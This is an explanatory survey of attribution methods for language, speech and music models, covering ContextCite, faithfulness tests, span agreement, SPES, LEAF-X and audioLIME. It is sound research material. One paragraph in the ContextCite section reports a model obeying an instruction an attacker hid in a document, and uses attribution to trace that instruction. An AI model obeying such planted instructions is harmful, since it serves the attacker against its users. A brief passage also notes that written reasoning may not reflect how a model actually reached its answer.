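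Random deletion can also find a fact that appears twice. Suppose the log-odds are 4 if either of two sentences is present and 0 if both are missing. Deleting one sentence at a time changes nothing, so both score 0. If random deletion keeps each sentence half the time, the average log-odds are 4 with the first sentence and 2 without it, and the same holds for the second. A linear model fitted without a penalty therefore gives each sentence a weight of 2. The model is still wrong by 1 in all four cases, because the two sentences interact.

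Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the statement's log-probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scored sentences. They also checked whether the scores could rank random deletions by their effect. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and one-at-a-time deletion. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

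The second test favours ContextCite because the method fits its weights to the same kind of random deletion. One of the datasets was HotpotQA, on which additive summaries did poorly in Kang and colleagues' tests. Both results can hold, since a ranking can be right even when the predicted sizes are wrong, and the two teams used different models and outputs.

Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its answers were correct when it saw only the sentences ContextCite scored highest instead of the full context. Answering again from those sentences alone also improved its accuracy. When an attacker had hidden an instruction in a document and the model obeyed it, that instruction received the highest score more than 95% of the time. Every answer has a highest-scored sentence, though, so a person still has to check whether it is an attack.

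### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the answer harder to attribute. When ContextCite scores a statement, it keeps everything the model wrote before that statement unchanged. Suppose a document gives a town's population as 4,200, and the model writes "The town has 4,200 residents and a third are children" and then answers "1,400". Deleting the document's sentence hardly changes the probability of "1,400", because 4,200 still appears in the model's reasoning. The sentence therefore scores close to zero, even though the answer came from it.

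One solution is to attribute the reasoning sentence as well and follow the chain back to the document. Another is to delete the document and let the model reason again, which captures the full effect but requires a way to compare different answers.

Attribution can also test whether a model used the reasoning it wrote. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* repeats a common warning that written reasoning can sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. If deleting a step barely changes the answer, the model may not have needed that step, or the same information could be available elsewhere in the text.

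### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two standard tests of faithfulness select the words with the highest scores and measure what happens without them and with nothing else:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the selected words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(selected words only)

Here f is usually the probability of the model's prediction. A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because removing it destroys the prediction, and a sufficiency close to zero, because it preserves the prediction alone. The two can favour different selections. The invented sentiment model scored "not very good" at −3, so the phrase has 3 points of evidence for a negative verdict. Using the points in place of a probability gives:

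| Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 8 | 2 |
| "good" | 2 | 6 |
| "not" and "good" | 3 | 1 |

"Not" wins on comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves the very positive "very good". "Not" and "good" together win on sufficiency.

Both tests run the model on texts unlike anything it saw in training, a weakness they share with interventional Shapley values. A large drop may mean that the model relied on the missing words or that the broken text disrupted its prediction. The problem can be worse for sufficiency, which may leave only a handful of unconnected words from a long review. The problem can also make a poor method look good. If deleting a word disrupts the prediction because the remaining text is broken, a method based on deletion will give that word a high score, and a test based on deletion will confirm the score.

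One remedy, which Hooker and colleagues proposed for images in 2019, is to remove the highest-scored parts from the training data too and train a new model. The new model has been trained on data with these gaps, so a fall in accuracy means that useful information is missing. But this tests a different model from the original. If "good" and a thumbs-up symbol always appear together, and the original model used only "good", the new model can learn to use the symbol instead, and removing "good" will seem harmless. Comparing six methods at five levels of removal also takes 30 training runs, which is unrealistic for a large language model.

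Guide Labs avoids the need for a second model by training with masks. For each text, it picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The training texts therefore range from almost intact to almost entirely masked, and both tests can replace words with masks without giving the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

### Agreement on words and phrases

Another check compares methods with each other. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) asked whether methods that select different words at least select the same phrases. They trained DistilBERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then applied six methods to it. They used a parser to divide the sentences into short phrases, or spans, and counted a span as selected if a method picked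 any word in it.

Their agreement score for two methods is 0.5 if the selections have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For example, two four-word selections that share two words score 0.67. The average score was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans.

Some methods seem to point to the same phrase through different words. Kamp and colleagues looked at two-word phrases such as "the ships" that both the plain gradient and gradient times input had selected. In 1,951 of them the plain gradient picked the noun, and in 899 of those gradient times input picked the determiner. For three of the methods, about a tenth of the top four choices were punctuation.

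The rise in agreement from 0.61 on tokens to 0.69 on spans is weaker evidence than it looks, because methods agree more on spans by chance. Kamp and colleagues compared each method with a randomly shuffled copy of its own scores. Agreement with the copy was 0.56 to 0.60 on tokens and 0.64 to 0.69 on spans, depending on the method. On average, agreement between real methods was only about 0.03 above chance on either measure. Kamp and colleagues also reported a lower baseline, 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, which made the gain on spans look larger. But that baseline assumed that every method selects four tokens per text, and some selected about seven.

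Agreement between pairs of methods varied widely around the average. LIME and a version of SHAP reached 0.78 on tokens and 0.82 on spans, while Integrated Gradients never agreed with another method more than with its own shuffled scores. Kamp and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input may be among the less faithful of the six, but warn that some methods may agree because of how they work. LIME and SHAP both remove words and measure how the output changes, so they could share the same errors.

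## Attribution in speech models

A language model receives text already split into tokens, which gives the user a starting point for choosing what to score. A recording has no such divisions. At the usual rate of 16,000 air-pressure values a second, a three-second command contains 48,000 values, and a gradient method scores each one. *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025), an Interspeech conference tutorial, describes work on explaining speech models as lagging behind similar work on images and text.

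Neighbouring values also carry nearly the same information. In a 100 Hz tone, about the pitch of a deep voice, each value differs from the next by at most 4% of the tone's amplitude. A network can recover a missing value from the ones around it, so any single value has a tiny effect. Setting a value to zero may also add a click, because it creates a sudden gap in a smooth wave.

Words and speech sounds are the obvious larger units, but someone has to find their boundaries first, and wav2vec 2.0 combines information across those boundaries. Intonation can also make the same sentence a statement or a question, but a score for each word can't show whether the model used the word itself or how the speaker said it.

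### Waveforms, spectrograms and learned features

Speech models take several kinds of input, and each limits what an attribution can show:

| Input | What receives a score | Main drawback for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | air pressure at one instant | shows when, but not which frequencies |
| Spectrogram | energy in one frequency band during one short frame | takes training to read |
| MFCCs | a number summarising the shape of the spectrum in one frame | hard to relate to a particular sound |
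| Learned features | one of the numbers that the model's first layers compute for each frame | no known acoustic meaning |

MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) are a compact representation of sound related to the spectrogram and common in older speech recognisers. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Speech Models*, argue that an explanation should cover both time and frequency whenever the model's input does. They criticise *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) for scoring segments of the waveform even though the recognisers take frequency-based inputs.

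A user can also attribute to a spectrogram when the model takes a waveform. The short-time Fourier transform turns a waveform into a spectrogram, and its inverse turns the spectrogram back into a waveform. Shen and colleagues placed the inverse transform in front of wav2vec 2.0, so that the combined network takes a spectrogram Z:

g(Z) = f(inverse transform of Z)

The output is the same as before, but backpropagation now continues through the transform and gives every cell of the spectrogram a score. A deletion method can likewise blank out a frequency band before the sound reaches the model. With silence as the baseline, Integrated Gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(silence) whether they are assigned to the waveform or to the spectrogram. Each cell of Z contains both a strength and a phase (the position of the wave in its cycle), but the spectrograms that phoneticians read show only the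 strength, so the user has to merge two scores per cell or hold the phase fixed.

Attribution methods can give different results even for the same input features. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone et al., 2022) compared three methods on DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that predicts each letter from 19 frames of 26 MFCCs each. Saliency was highest for the lowest and some of the highest coefficients. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave more relevance to the lowest ten. Sampled Shapley values were spread evenly over the coefficients but differed between frames with letters and frames with spaces. The researchers slightly preferred relevance propagation because it was fast and detailed, but they had no correct answers to check any of the maps against.

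### Nine versions of one model

Shen and colleagues measured reliability, which does not require correct answers. They fine-tuned wav2vec2-base nine times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested whether an attribution method highlighted the same parts of a recording in all nine models.

The models learned three tasks. Two of them, identifying the speaker and identifying the speaker's gender, used 12,040 recordings of 40 people. The third was to identify the intent of a spoken command by choosing an action, an object and a location. The researchers expected intent to depend on particular words and the other two tasks to depend mostly on the sound of the voice. They kept the model's first layers fixed, so all nine versions received the same learned features.

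The researchers tested Saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Feature Ablation (also called occlusion). For LIME and Feature Ablation, they replaced 10-millisecond spans of the waveform with silence, since altering single values would have taken too much computation. For each pair of models, they took the 20% of input parts with the highest scores and calculated the fraction that the two models shared. If the input has 100 parts and 12 of the top 20 match, the agreement is 0.6. Random scores would give an average agreement of about 0.2.

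Agreement was below 0.6 for nearly every combination of method, task and input type. The exception was Integrated Gradients on learned features for gender, with a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable method, while LIME was often barely above the random level. A three-second recording has 300 spans of 10 milliseconds, and LIME has to estimate a weight for each from random deletions. Some of its disagreement may therefore be sampling error, which also affected KernelSHAP.

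Averaging the scores within each word did not help, even for intent. But silencing whole words sharply raised agreement on intent, although less for location than for action and object. In a five-word command, the top 20% is a single word, so high agreement means two models usually depend most on the same word. For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

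Averaging and silencing can give different results when a word contains redundant evidence. If any one of ten spans is enough to recognise "kitchen", deleting one span at a time changes nothing, so the average score is 0. Silencing the whole word, however, changes the output.

This is a problem for Fucci and colleagues' advice to score the smallest units and combine them into words afterwards. They worry that altering whole words imposes human units on a model that may use shorter or longer stretches of sound. Their concern is fair if the question is which stretches the model uses, but for a question about words, the results for intent support altering the words directly.

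### Do equally accurate models use the same features?

The experiment treats disagreement between the nine models as a fault in the attribution method. This is justified only if the models really use the same evidence. Shen and colleagues assume that they do, because all nine started from the same pretrained model and ended up almost equally accurate. As support, they report how well the models' answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement:

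| Task | Accuracy | Agreement on all test recordings | Agreement where at least one model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker | 99.0% | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Intent: action | 99.7% | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Intent: object | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Intent: location | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.591 |

The third column is high mainly because the models are nearly always right, and models that are right for different reasons would score just as high. The last column is more informative, and its value for gender is low. But the gender test set has about 2,400 recordings and each model gets only two or three wrong, so that value is based on a few dozen recordings at most.

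Models can also reach the same answer about a speaker's gender from different evidence. Gender affects both the pitch of the voice and its formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. One model could rely on pitch and another on formants, or they could use different moments in the same sentence, since the voice is present throughout. An accurate attribution method would then produce different maps for the two models.

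Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Feature Ablation involve no random sampling, so they would give the same scores if repeated on the same model. When scores disagree between models, the cause is therefore a difference between the models, although it could be only erratic gradients that hardly affect the output. One could test this by silencing the spans that score highest for one model and running both models on the result. If both outputs change equally, the models depend on the same spans and the attribution has missed it, whereas if only the first model's output changes, they depend on different spans. Until someone runs this test, the low agreement on gender and speaker identity shows that a map from one model is a poor guide to another, but not that the map is wrong about its own model.

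### Checking maps against hand-labelled sounds

Phoneme recognition, in which a model transcribes individual speech sounds, allows a more direct check, because linguists have marked by hand where each sound begins and ends in the TIMIT recordings. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, ran a recogniser from the Kaldi toolkit on recordings of 630 speakers reading the same sentence. For each sound in the transcript, they silenced random segments, recorded whether the sound still appeared in the new transcript, and fitted a LIME regression to these yes-or-no results. They then checked whether the segment containing the sound was among the highest-scored.

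| Version of LIME | Correct segment first | Correct segment in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled segments, anywhere in the recording | 40% | 62% |
| Hand-labelled segments, within a sliding window | 49% | 76% |
| 70-millisecond segments, within a sliding window | 86% | 96% |

A random ranking put the correct segment in the top three 6% to 12% of the time. The first improvement probably came from limiting the deletions to a short window, which leaves the rest of the sentence intact. The second, larger improvement is partly due to the scoring. Nearly 40% of the hand-labelled segments overlap more than one 70-millisecond segment, usually two, and Wu and colleagues counted the answer as correct if any of the overlapping segments ranked high enough.

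The labels also show where a sound occurs, which isn't necessarily the part of the recording the model relies on to identify it. A recogniser can identify a vowel partly from the consonant next to it, or predict a sound from the ones before. A method that reported this correctly would score lower. The test is therefore best at catching methods that point to a completely different part of the recording, and a single sentence provides little evidence for choosing between good methods.

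### A separate map for each output word

Like a text generator, a modern speech recogniser produces one token at a time and uses its earlier output as input, so each token needs its own attribution map. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) computes two sets of scores per token, one for the spectrogram and one for the earlier tokens.

SPES groups neighbouring spectrogram cells of similar energy into patches that follow the visible patterns. It masks about half of the patches at random, runs the model, and repeats this 20,000 times. After each run, it compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with the original ones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets are identical. A patch's score is the average divergence over the runs that masked it. The divergence is never negative, so the score shows how much a patch matters but not whether it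 raised or lowered the token's probability.

The method fills masked patches with the recording's average energy instead of silence. The model was trained with masks of the same kind, so the altered inputs should be closer to its training data than a recording with silent gaps.

The researchers tested SPES on models that transcribe English talks or translate them into German and Spanish. For transcription, they removed the highest-scored cells in steps of 5% and measured the area under the curve of word errors, where higher is better and the maximum is 100. SPES scored 92.5, compared with 71.4 for a method that masked single cells. A version of SPES that used a plain grid of patches scored 90.7, so most of the gain seems to come from masking cells in groups rather than from the shape of the groups.

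The audio maps were scattered for punctuation marks and for the word "years", which often follows a number the model has already written. The score for a closing bracket often came from the opening bracket. A user who looked only at the spectrogram would miss the evidence in the text.

Running a large recogniser 20,000 times is expensive. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, use the attention weights that the model computes anyway. Their method, LEAF-X, gives more influence to attention heads that concentrate on a few frames of audio:

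weight of a head = (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ)

H is the entropy of the head's attention, a measure of how evenly it is spread, T is the number of frames, and τ is a setting, usually near 1. With four frames and τ = 1, a head with attention of 0.97 on one frame and 0.01 on each of the others gets a weight of 0.88, while a head that attends equally to all four gets 0. LEAF-X averages the heads in each layer with these weights and combines the layers into one score per frame. It can also multiply each attention weight by the slope of the token's log-probability, and give more influence to layers whose removal makes the token less likely. The basic version takes one forward pass, and testing the effect of removing layers adds at most one pass per layer for each token.

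The June 2026 paper tests LEAF-X on Whisper-large-v3 and on Canary-Qwen-2.5B, which joins a speech encoder to a language model. These are some of the results of its deletion test, where lower is better:

| Method | Whisper, audiobooks | Canary-Qwen, TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Attention weights alone | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| SaCo (attention with gradients) | 0.51 | 0.52 |
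| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Ranjan and colleagues rescaled the results to lie between 0 and 1, so the table doesn't show how far the probability of a token fell. They estimate the variation between runs at 0.03 to 0.08. The lead over LIME is much larger than this variation, unlike the lead over SaCo. Without the entropy weighting, the score on Whisper was 0.57, close to that of attention alone.

They call these measures proxies and recommend LEAF-X as an aid to checking transcripts, since a sharply focused map doesn't prove that the word is correct. The maps can become diffuse or shift in noisy or overlapping speech, and they depend on the entropy settings. The tests covered only two models and two collections of recordings, and didn't examine whether the maps help people. LEAF-X scores only time, so it can show when the evidence for a word occurred but not at which frequencies.

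### Why the feminine form?

When a speech translation model translates "I am curious" into Italian, it has to choose between "sono curiosa", if the speaker is a woman, and "sono curioso", if the speaker is a man. The English words don't indicate the speaker's gender, but the voice might. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts SPES to explain this choice.

Contrastive methods for text often subtract the effect on one word's probability from the effect on the other's. This works badly when one form is much more likely. Suppose the model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.90 and "curioso" 0.01, and masking two different patches has these effects:

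| Masked patch | "curiosa" | "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.445 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Masking patch A halves the probability of both forms, so the patch contains evidence for the word "curious" but none about gender. Masking patch B makes the masculine form ten times as likely, yet the difference score still ranks A first. Conti and colleagues therefore measure how far masking reduces the feminine form's share of the two forms' combined probability, p(curiosa) / (p(curiosa) + p(curioso)). This share depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, as the logit difference does in text.

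For English to French, maps based on the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps, while maps based on the relative score had a correlation of 0.33. When the top 2% of the spectrogram according to the difference score was removed, the model produced either form of the word in fewer than 20% of cases. With the relative score, it still did so in over 30% of cases after 20% of the spectrogram was removed.

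In a second paper, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, used these maps to find out how translation models infer gender. They removed between 1% and 20% of the most important parts of the spectrogram, which changed the predicted gender in 37% to 47% of examples across three languages and two types of model. For the Transformer, the type that chose the correct gender more often, they found:

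| Translation into | Gender changed, all examples | Originally feminine | Originally masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 40.7% | 60.8% | 19.2% |
| French | 46.8% | 66.7% | 24.9% |
| Italian | 37.0% | 52.2% | 21.1% |

The gap between the last two columns suggests that the model defaults to the masculine. When the researchers replaced the audio information with zeros, the part of the Transformer that produces the translation still favoured masculine forms, with an average share of 0.74 to 0.81. This default makes the feminine results harder to interpret, because any damage to the recording could push the model back towards the masculine. Removing equally large regions at random would show how much of the effect is specific to the highlighted ones. A return to the default can't explain the masculine examples that became feminine.

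Conti and colleagues then examined the maps of the examples that changed. The highest scores lay between 350 and 2,500 Hz, with peaks near the first two formants, although pitch was the expected cue. Pitch may still contribute, since nearly every change involved removing at least some of the pitch region. By contrast, Fucci and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which the low frequencies associated with pitch received higher scores for a gender classifier. Networks can evidently use different cues to identify a speaker's gender, which is another reason to doubt that equally accurate models must rely on the same evidence.

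For the Transformer, "I" had the highest score in 36% to 46% of the changed examples. The model seems to connect the adjective to the speaker through the pronoun and to take the gender from how the pronoun sounds. The less accurate models did this less often. All the models were trained on a single collection of talks, and speech models built on large language models may work differently. The maps also explain only the changed examples, which were fewer than half.

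### Features a listener or a phonetician can use

For most users, the practical unit is a word or a short span of time, which they can play back. A spectrogram map is more useful to a phonetician, who can compare it with known properties of speech sounds. Fucci and colleagues made this comparison for the words "so" and "no". The maps for "so" had high scores above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of "s" has most of its energy, and those for "no" had a peak near 300 Hz, where "n" produces a low murmur.

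*Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) extends the comparison to three classes of sound in an English recogniser. For vowels, the first two formants mattered more than the third and fourth. The important frequencies were more sharply defined for hissing sounds such as "s" than for softer ones such as "f". In sounds like "p" and "t", the burst of air scored higher than the closure before it. The match with phonetic theory was weaker for sounds whose frequencies are less distinct.

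A closure may get a low score because of the baseline. Replacing a nearly silent closure with silence changes almost nothing, even if the model uses the closure to recognise the sound. SPES avoids this problem by filling the closure with average energy instead.

Some features have no location in a spectrogram. Intonation is a movement of pitch over a whole phrase, and speaking rate is a property of the timing, so a program can't isolate either one by masking a cell or patch. Shen and colleagues note that standard attribution methods don't apply directly to such features. A user can instead change the feature throughout the recording, for example by raising the pitch or slowing the speech, and measure how the output changes. Pastor and colleagues did this in 2024 with pitch, speaking rate and background noise. The method gives one number for each feature, and a listener can understand these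 features without reading a spectrogram.

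## Attribution in music models

A speech recording usually contains one voice at a time, but in music several instruments often play at once and their frequencies overlap. For example, an A at 220 Hz produces overtones at 440, 660 and 880 Hz, and an E at 330 Hz produces one at 660 Hz. If a piano plays the A and a guitar plays the E, a high attribution score at 660 Hz doesn't show which instrument mattered.

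Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, point out two differences between spectrograms and photographs. An object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it, but simultaneous sounds can all be heard. An instrument's overtones also lie in separate frequency bands, so the instrument doesn't form one connected region in the spectrogram. Playing back a highlighted region therefore gives a filtered fragment of everything that sounded there.

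Chord recognition is an exception. *Chord Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) describes earlier saliency maps by Korzeniowski and Widmer that clearly matched the notes in the chord. The frequency bands of the input were spaced like musical notes, and notes are what define a chord. For a label such as "rock" or "sad", other input parts may be more useful:

| Input part | What its score can show | Main weakness |
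|---|---|---|
| Time segment | when the evidence occurred | combines all the instruments playing then |
| Time-frequency block | when, and in which range of frequencies | combines instruments that overlap in frequency |
| Separated track | which instrument or voice | depends on a program that separates the sounds |
| Learned sound component | which recurring pattern of frequencies | may not match anything a listener can name |
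| Word in the lyrics | which word of the text | leaves out how the singer performs it |

### SLIME

Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) adapted LIME to music in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*. Their method, SLIME, divides a recording into time segments, frequency bands or time-frequency blocks and uses LIME to score them.

Mishra and colleagues first applied it to two programs that detect singing, a decision tree with 71.4% accuracy and a random forest with 76.3%. Both programs correctly detected singing in two one-second clips in which the singer was silent more than half the time. Four of the tree's six highest-scoring segments contained only instruments, compared with one of the forest's six. The researchers suspected that the tree was responding to the start of instrumental notes. Two clips are little evidence for this, but the researchers now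 had a specific fault to look for.

Time segments can't separate a singer from a band when both perform throughout an excerpt. When analysing a neural network, Mishra and colleagues therefore divided 1.6-second excerpts into 24 time-frequency blocks. Across 1,349 excerpts, the three blocks with the highest SLIME scores contained an average of 46.5% of the points highlighted by a saliency map, compared with the 12.5% expected from three random blocks. The figure for individual excerpts ranged from below 10% to 100%. Mishra and colleagues suggest that SLIME does badly where the network is highly nonlinear, but some disagreement is normal because the two methods measure different things.

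### audioLIME step by step

Haunschmid and colleagues use instrument tracks as the input parts. They introduced the method in a shorter paper, *audioLIME* (2020), and it works as follows:

1. A source separation program splits the recording into tracks, such as vocals, drums, bass, piano and everything else.
2. audioLIME switches tracks off at random and mixes the remaining ones.
3. The tagger, a network that assigns labels such as "rock" or "female vocalist", scores each mix.
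4. LIME's weighted regression fits a linear model to these scores. Each track's coefficient is its attribution.
5. The user listens to the tracks with the highest coefficients.

Five tracks allow only 32 mixes, so audioLIME can try them all and produce the same explanation every time. An earlier method with about 300 spectrogram regions needed 50,000 samples per explanation. Dividing each track into ten time segments would produce 50 input parts and require sampling again.

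To test audioLIME, researchers trained networks to tell guitars from pianos using mixes in which drums accompanied every guitar and no piano. The networks were 99.9% accurate on new mixes of the same kind and 12.6% accurate when drums accompanied the pianos instead. When the networks answered "guitar" on these reversed mixes, audioLIME gave drums the highest score more than 99% of the time, whether it used the original tracks or tracks separated from the mix. The pattern did not appear with untrained networks.

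The test was fairly easy, because one cause almost determined the answer and drums sound very different from the other instruments. Haunschmid and colleagues analysed 478 three-second snippets of real music from six songs that a tagger had labelled hip-hop. Vocals contributed most to a high hip-hop score. The attribution scores can't show whether the tagger relied on the rhythm of the words, the sound of the voice or an effect the producer added.

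### Errors from separation and from the linear fit

An audioLIME score can be wrong for two reasons, which two invented taggers can illustrate.

The first tagger's score for "rock" is 5 times the amount of guitar in the mix. If the separation program puts a fifth of the guitar into the vocal track, the linear model gives the vocals a score of 1 and the guitar a score of 4, crediting the voice with part of the guitar's effect. Only better separation would correct this error, because the linear model already fits every mix perfectly.

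The second tagger gives 4 points for "rock" if guitar and drums play together, and 0 otherwise. As with "not good", this interaction means that no linear model can match the scores for all four mixes, even with perfect separation.

Researchers can measure the effect of separation by repeating the analysis with the original studio tracks, if they have them. Haunschmid and colleagues did this for the hip-hop songs and found extremely similar results. Adding an extra track with whatever the separation program had left out made no difference.

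Separation is still far from perfect. In *Retrieving Individual Stems from Music Mixtures with Slot Embeddings* (2026), a search system ranked the right track first 75.1% of the time when given isolated instruments, but only 53.2% when given the output of HT-Demucs, a separation program. This evidence is indirect, because a tagger may not need the details the search system uses.

*AnomSep* (2026), which detects unusual environmental sounds, raises the further problem that a classifier may not make the same prediction for the extracted sound played back as an explanation. For instance, the second tagger gives the guitar track alone a score of 0. A user can check for this by running the tagger once on the extracted sound. AnomSep avoids the problem by calculating its anomaly score directly from the sound it plays to the user.

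### Adding the lyrics

*MusicLIME* (Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to models that receive both a recording and its lyrics. It divides the recording into ten time segments and separates each into vocals, drums, bass and other instruments. It then fits one linear model to 5,000 altered versions of the song, using the 40 audio parts and the individual words as inputs.

The researchers trained models on about 50,000 songs to recognise nine genres and nine emotions:

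| Input | Genre accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | 45.1% | 32.3% |
| Audio | 53.8% | 48.3% |
| Both | 57.3% | 48.5% |

In the explanations, lyrics mattered most for predicting hip hop and audio for predicting punk, while both mattered for pop. Audio also mattered most for predicting emotion, which fits the tiny gain in accuracy from adding lyrics.

MusicLIME's weights for words and sounds are less comparable than they appear. To summarise a genre, MusicLIME averages the size of a part's weight, counting only songs where the weight isn't zero. A slang word with a weight of 0.3 in a single song would therefore rank above a vocal part that averages 0.1 over a hundred songs. Deleting a word from the text also leaves it audible in the singing. Sotirou and colleagues say the method reveals how audio and lyrics interact, but its linear model has no interaction term. They had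 not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

### Learned sound components

Source separation works only for the kinds of sound that the program knows. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, instead learn the components from the training recordings, using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF approximates a spectrogram X as the product of two matrices with no negative entries:

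X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a pattern of frequencies, and the corresponding row of H gives its strength at each moment. The researchers first learn 80 to 100 patterns and then keep W fixed. A second network, the interpreter, takes the classifier's hidden layers as input and produces H. They train it so that WH reconstructs the spectrogram and a simple calculation from H reproduces the classifier's output.

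That calculation takes a weighted average of each component's strength over time and multiplies it by a learned weight for the class. Suppose two components have average strengths of 2 and 4 and class weights of 3 and 0.5. They contribute 6 and 2, and dividing each by the larger contribution gives relevances of 1 and 0.33. The program selects the components with relevances above a chosen threshold, extracts them from the original recording with a filter, and plays them.

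These contributions are exact for the interpreter, which only imitates the classifier. On ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of environmental sound, the interpreter's top prediction matched the classifier's in 65.7% of cases, and its top five included the classifier's prediction in 88.2%. Removing all components with a relevance above 0.1 lowered the classifier's probability by a median of 0.113, while removing random components had almost no effect. The selected components therefore matter, but removing them usually left most of the classifier's confidence intact.

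Fifteen participants rated how well each explanation matched the sound named by the classifier. They preferred the NMF version to SLIME for music, dogs and alert signals, but preferred SLIME for machinery impacts. The ratings measure plausibility, as Parekh and colleagues acknowledge. "Music" was only one class in a set of New York street recordings, so the study provides little evidence about explaining genres or instruments. A follow-up, *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023), also used recordings of sound events. *LMAC-TD* (2024) replaces the fixed patterns with a separation network that produces the explanation from the classifier's internal representations.

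### Keeping altered music realistic

Removing part of a spectrogram can create a sound unlike any in the training data. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, trained a generative network to fill the gap with plausible sound. They applied it to single notes from NSynth, a library of instrument samples, and searched for the frequencies that a classifier needed. The search minimises

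½ · average of (f(x) − f(z))² + λ · amount kept

Here z is the note after the generator has replaced everything outside the kept part, and λ sets the penalty for keeping more. A low total means a small part of the note is enough to preserve the score.

For one guitar note, the search kept frequencies between 30 and 60 Hz. Heiß and colleagues report that only the guitar samples had a characteristic slope in this range. The range is below the lowest string of a standard guitar, which sounds at about 82 Hz, so the classifier may have been using a quirk of the recordings.

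The search also marked frequencies with almost no energy as important, which suggests that the classifier relied on the absence of sound there. Silencing those frequencies would have missed this because it barely changes the input, but a generator can add sound to them.

The results depend on the penalty. For mallet instruments, the strengths and phases of the frequencies both received low importance because the penalty outweighed the loss of information. For guitars as a class, strengths scored 0.0 and phases 0.999, although the single guitar note had seemed to depend on the strength of low frequencies. The generator had also not fully converged in training. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) describes the method more fully.

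Realistic alterations are easier to define for a model that reads written scores, because a program can edit the notes directly. *MUSE-Explainer* (2025) explains such models with counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would change the classification.

### Testing LIME with a known cause

In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) created recordings in which they knew what had caused a neural network's prediction. They made adversarial changes, designed to be inaudible, that switched the prediction between "singing" and "no singing". Some attacks altered the waveform and others the spectrogram. A good explanation of the new prediction should point to the changes that caused it.

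LIME scored 20 time-frequency segments per excerpt, using 8,192 altered copies, and replaced missing segments with average energy. For each type of attack, the researchers selected 20 excerpts from each of 16 songs. They then started again from the original excerpt and added the adversarial change only in the segments that LIME had scored highly. This is how often the answer switched:

| Attack and new answer | LIME's top three segments | All segments with a positive LIME score | Same number of segments, largest changes |
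|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform, "singing" | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| Spectrogram, "singing" | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Waveform, "no singing" | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Spectrogram, "no singing" | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Choosing segments by the size of the adversarial change, which a user would not normally know, worked better in every row.

In a stricter test, the researchers used only excerpts in which changing a single segment was enough to switch the answer. Overall, LIME ranked that segment first in fewer than half of them. Its R², which measures how well the linear model fits, could not identify the failures because it was only slightly higher for correct explanations than for incorrect ones, and the two ranges overlapped strongly. LIME did find large shapes that the researchers drew on spectrograms to fool the network, so a few convincing examples can hide a high failure rate.

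The failure may come partly from a difference in baselines. The adversarial change explains why the network's answer differs from its answer to the original excerpt, but LIME compares each segment with average energy, and unaltered singing elsewhere in the excerpt could matter more in that comparison. LIME's random copies also lack about half of the segments, while the attack was designed to work with all of them present. A user who has the original excerpt could better find out why the answer changed by restoring the original segments one at a time.

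Praher and colleagues tested only LIME, on one detector, and did not use separated tracks, so their result is more a reason for caution about explanations that use time-frequency blocks than a measure of audioLIME's accuracy. Researchers have also disagreed about how much the values used to replace removed parts of the input matter. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) found in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* that average energy was the best of several options, whereas Praher and colleagues found similar results with zeros, the minimum and the average.

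### Recent models

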